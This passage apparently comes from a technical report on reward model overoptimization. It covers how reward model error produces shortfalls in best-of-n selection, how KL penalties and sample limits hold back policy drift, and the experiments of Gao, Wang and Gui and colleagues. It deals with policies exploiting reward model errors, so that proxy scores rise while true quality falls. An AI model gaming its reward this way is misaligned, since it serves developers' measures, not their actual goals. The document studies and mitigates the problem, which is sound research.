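With a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at least 0.1 if the ideal response appears once in 16 samples, and at least 0.25 if it appears once in 100. The same typical error can cause a larger shortfall when excellent responses are rarer.

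### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model learned from. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, whichever penalty they used, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. In an exploratory run with a looser penalty, Wang and colleagues saw gold reward fall by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under two stricter penalties.

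The penalty restrains good changes as well as bad ones, and it can fail when the reward model's errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed. Distances are also hard to compare across methods. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a limit that works for one is a poor guide for the other.

For best-of-$n$, the developer can limit the number of samples directly. Gui and colleagues used half of their labelled data to find combinations of task and reward model whose top scores were unreliable, and to choose a lower sample limit for them. On the other half, the lower limits raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points in these six combinations, but by only 0.85 points across all 65. Their data had 32 responses per prompt, so a reward model whose top scores were reliable in this test could still have unreliable ones with 1,000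 responses.
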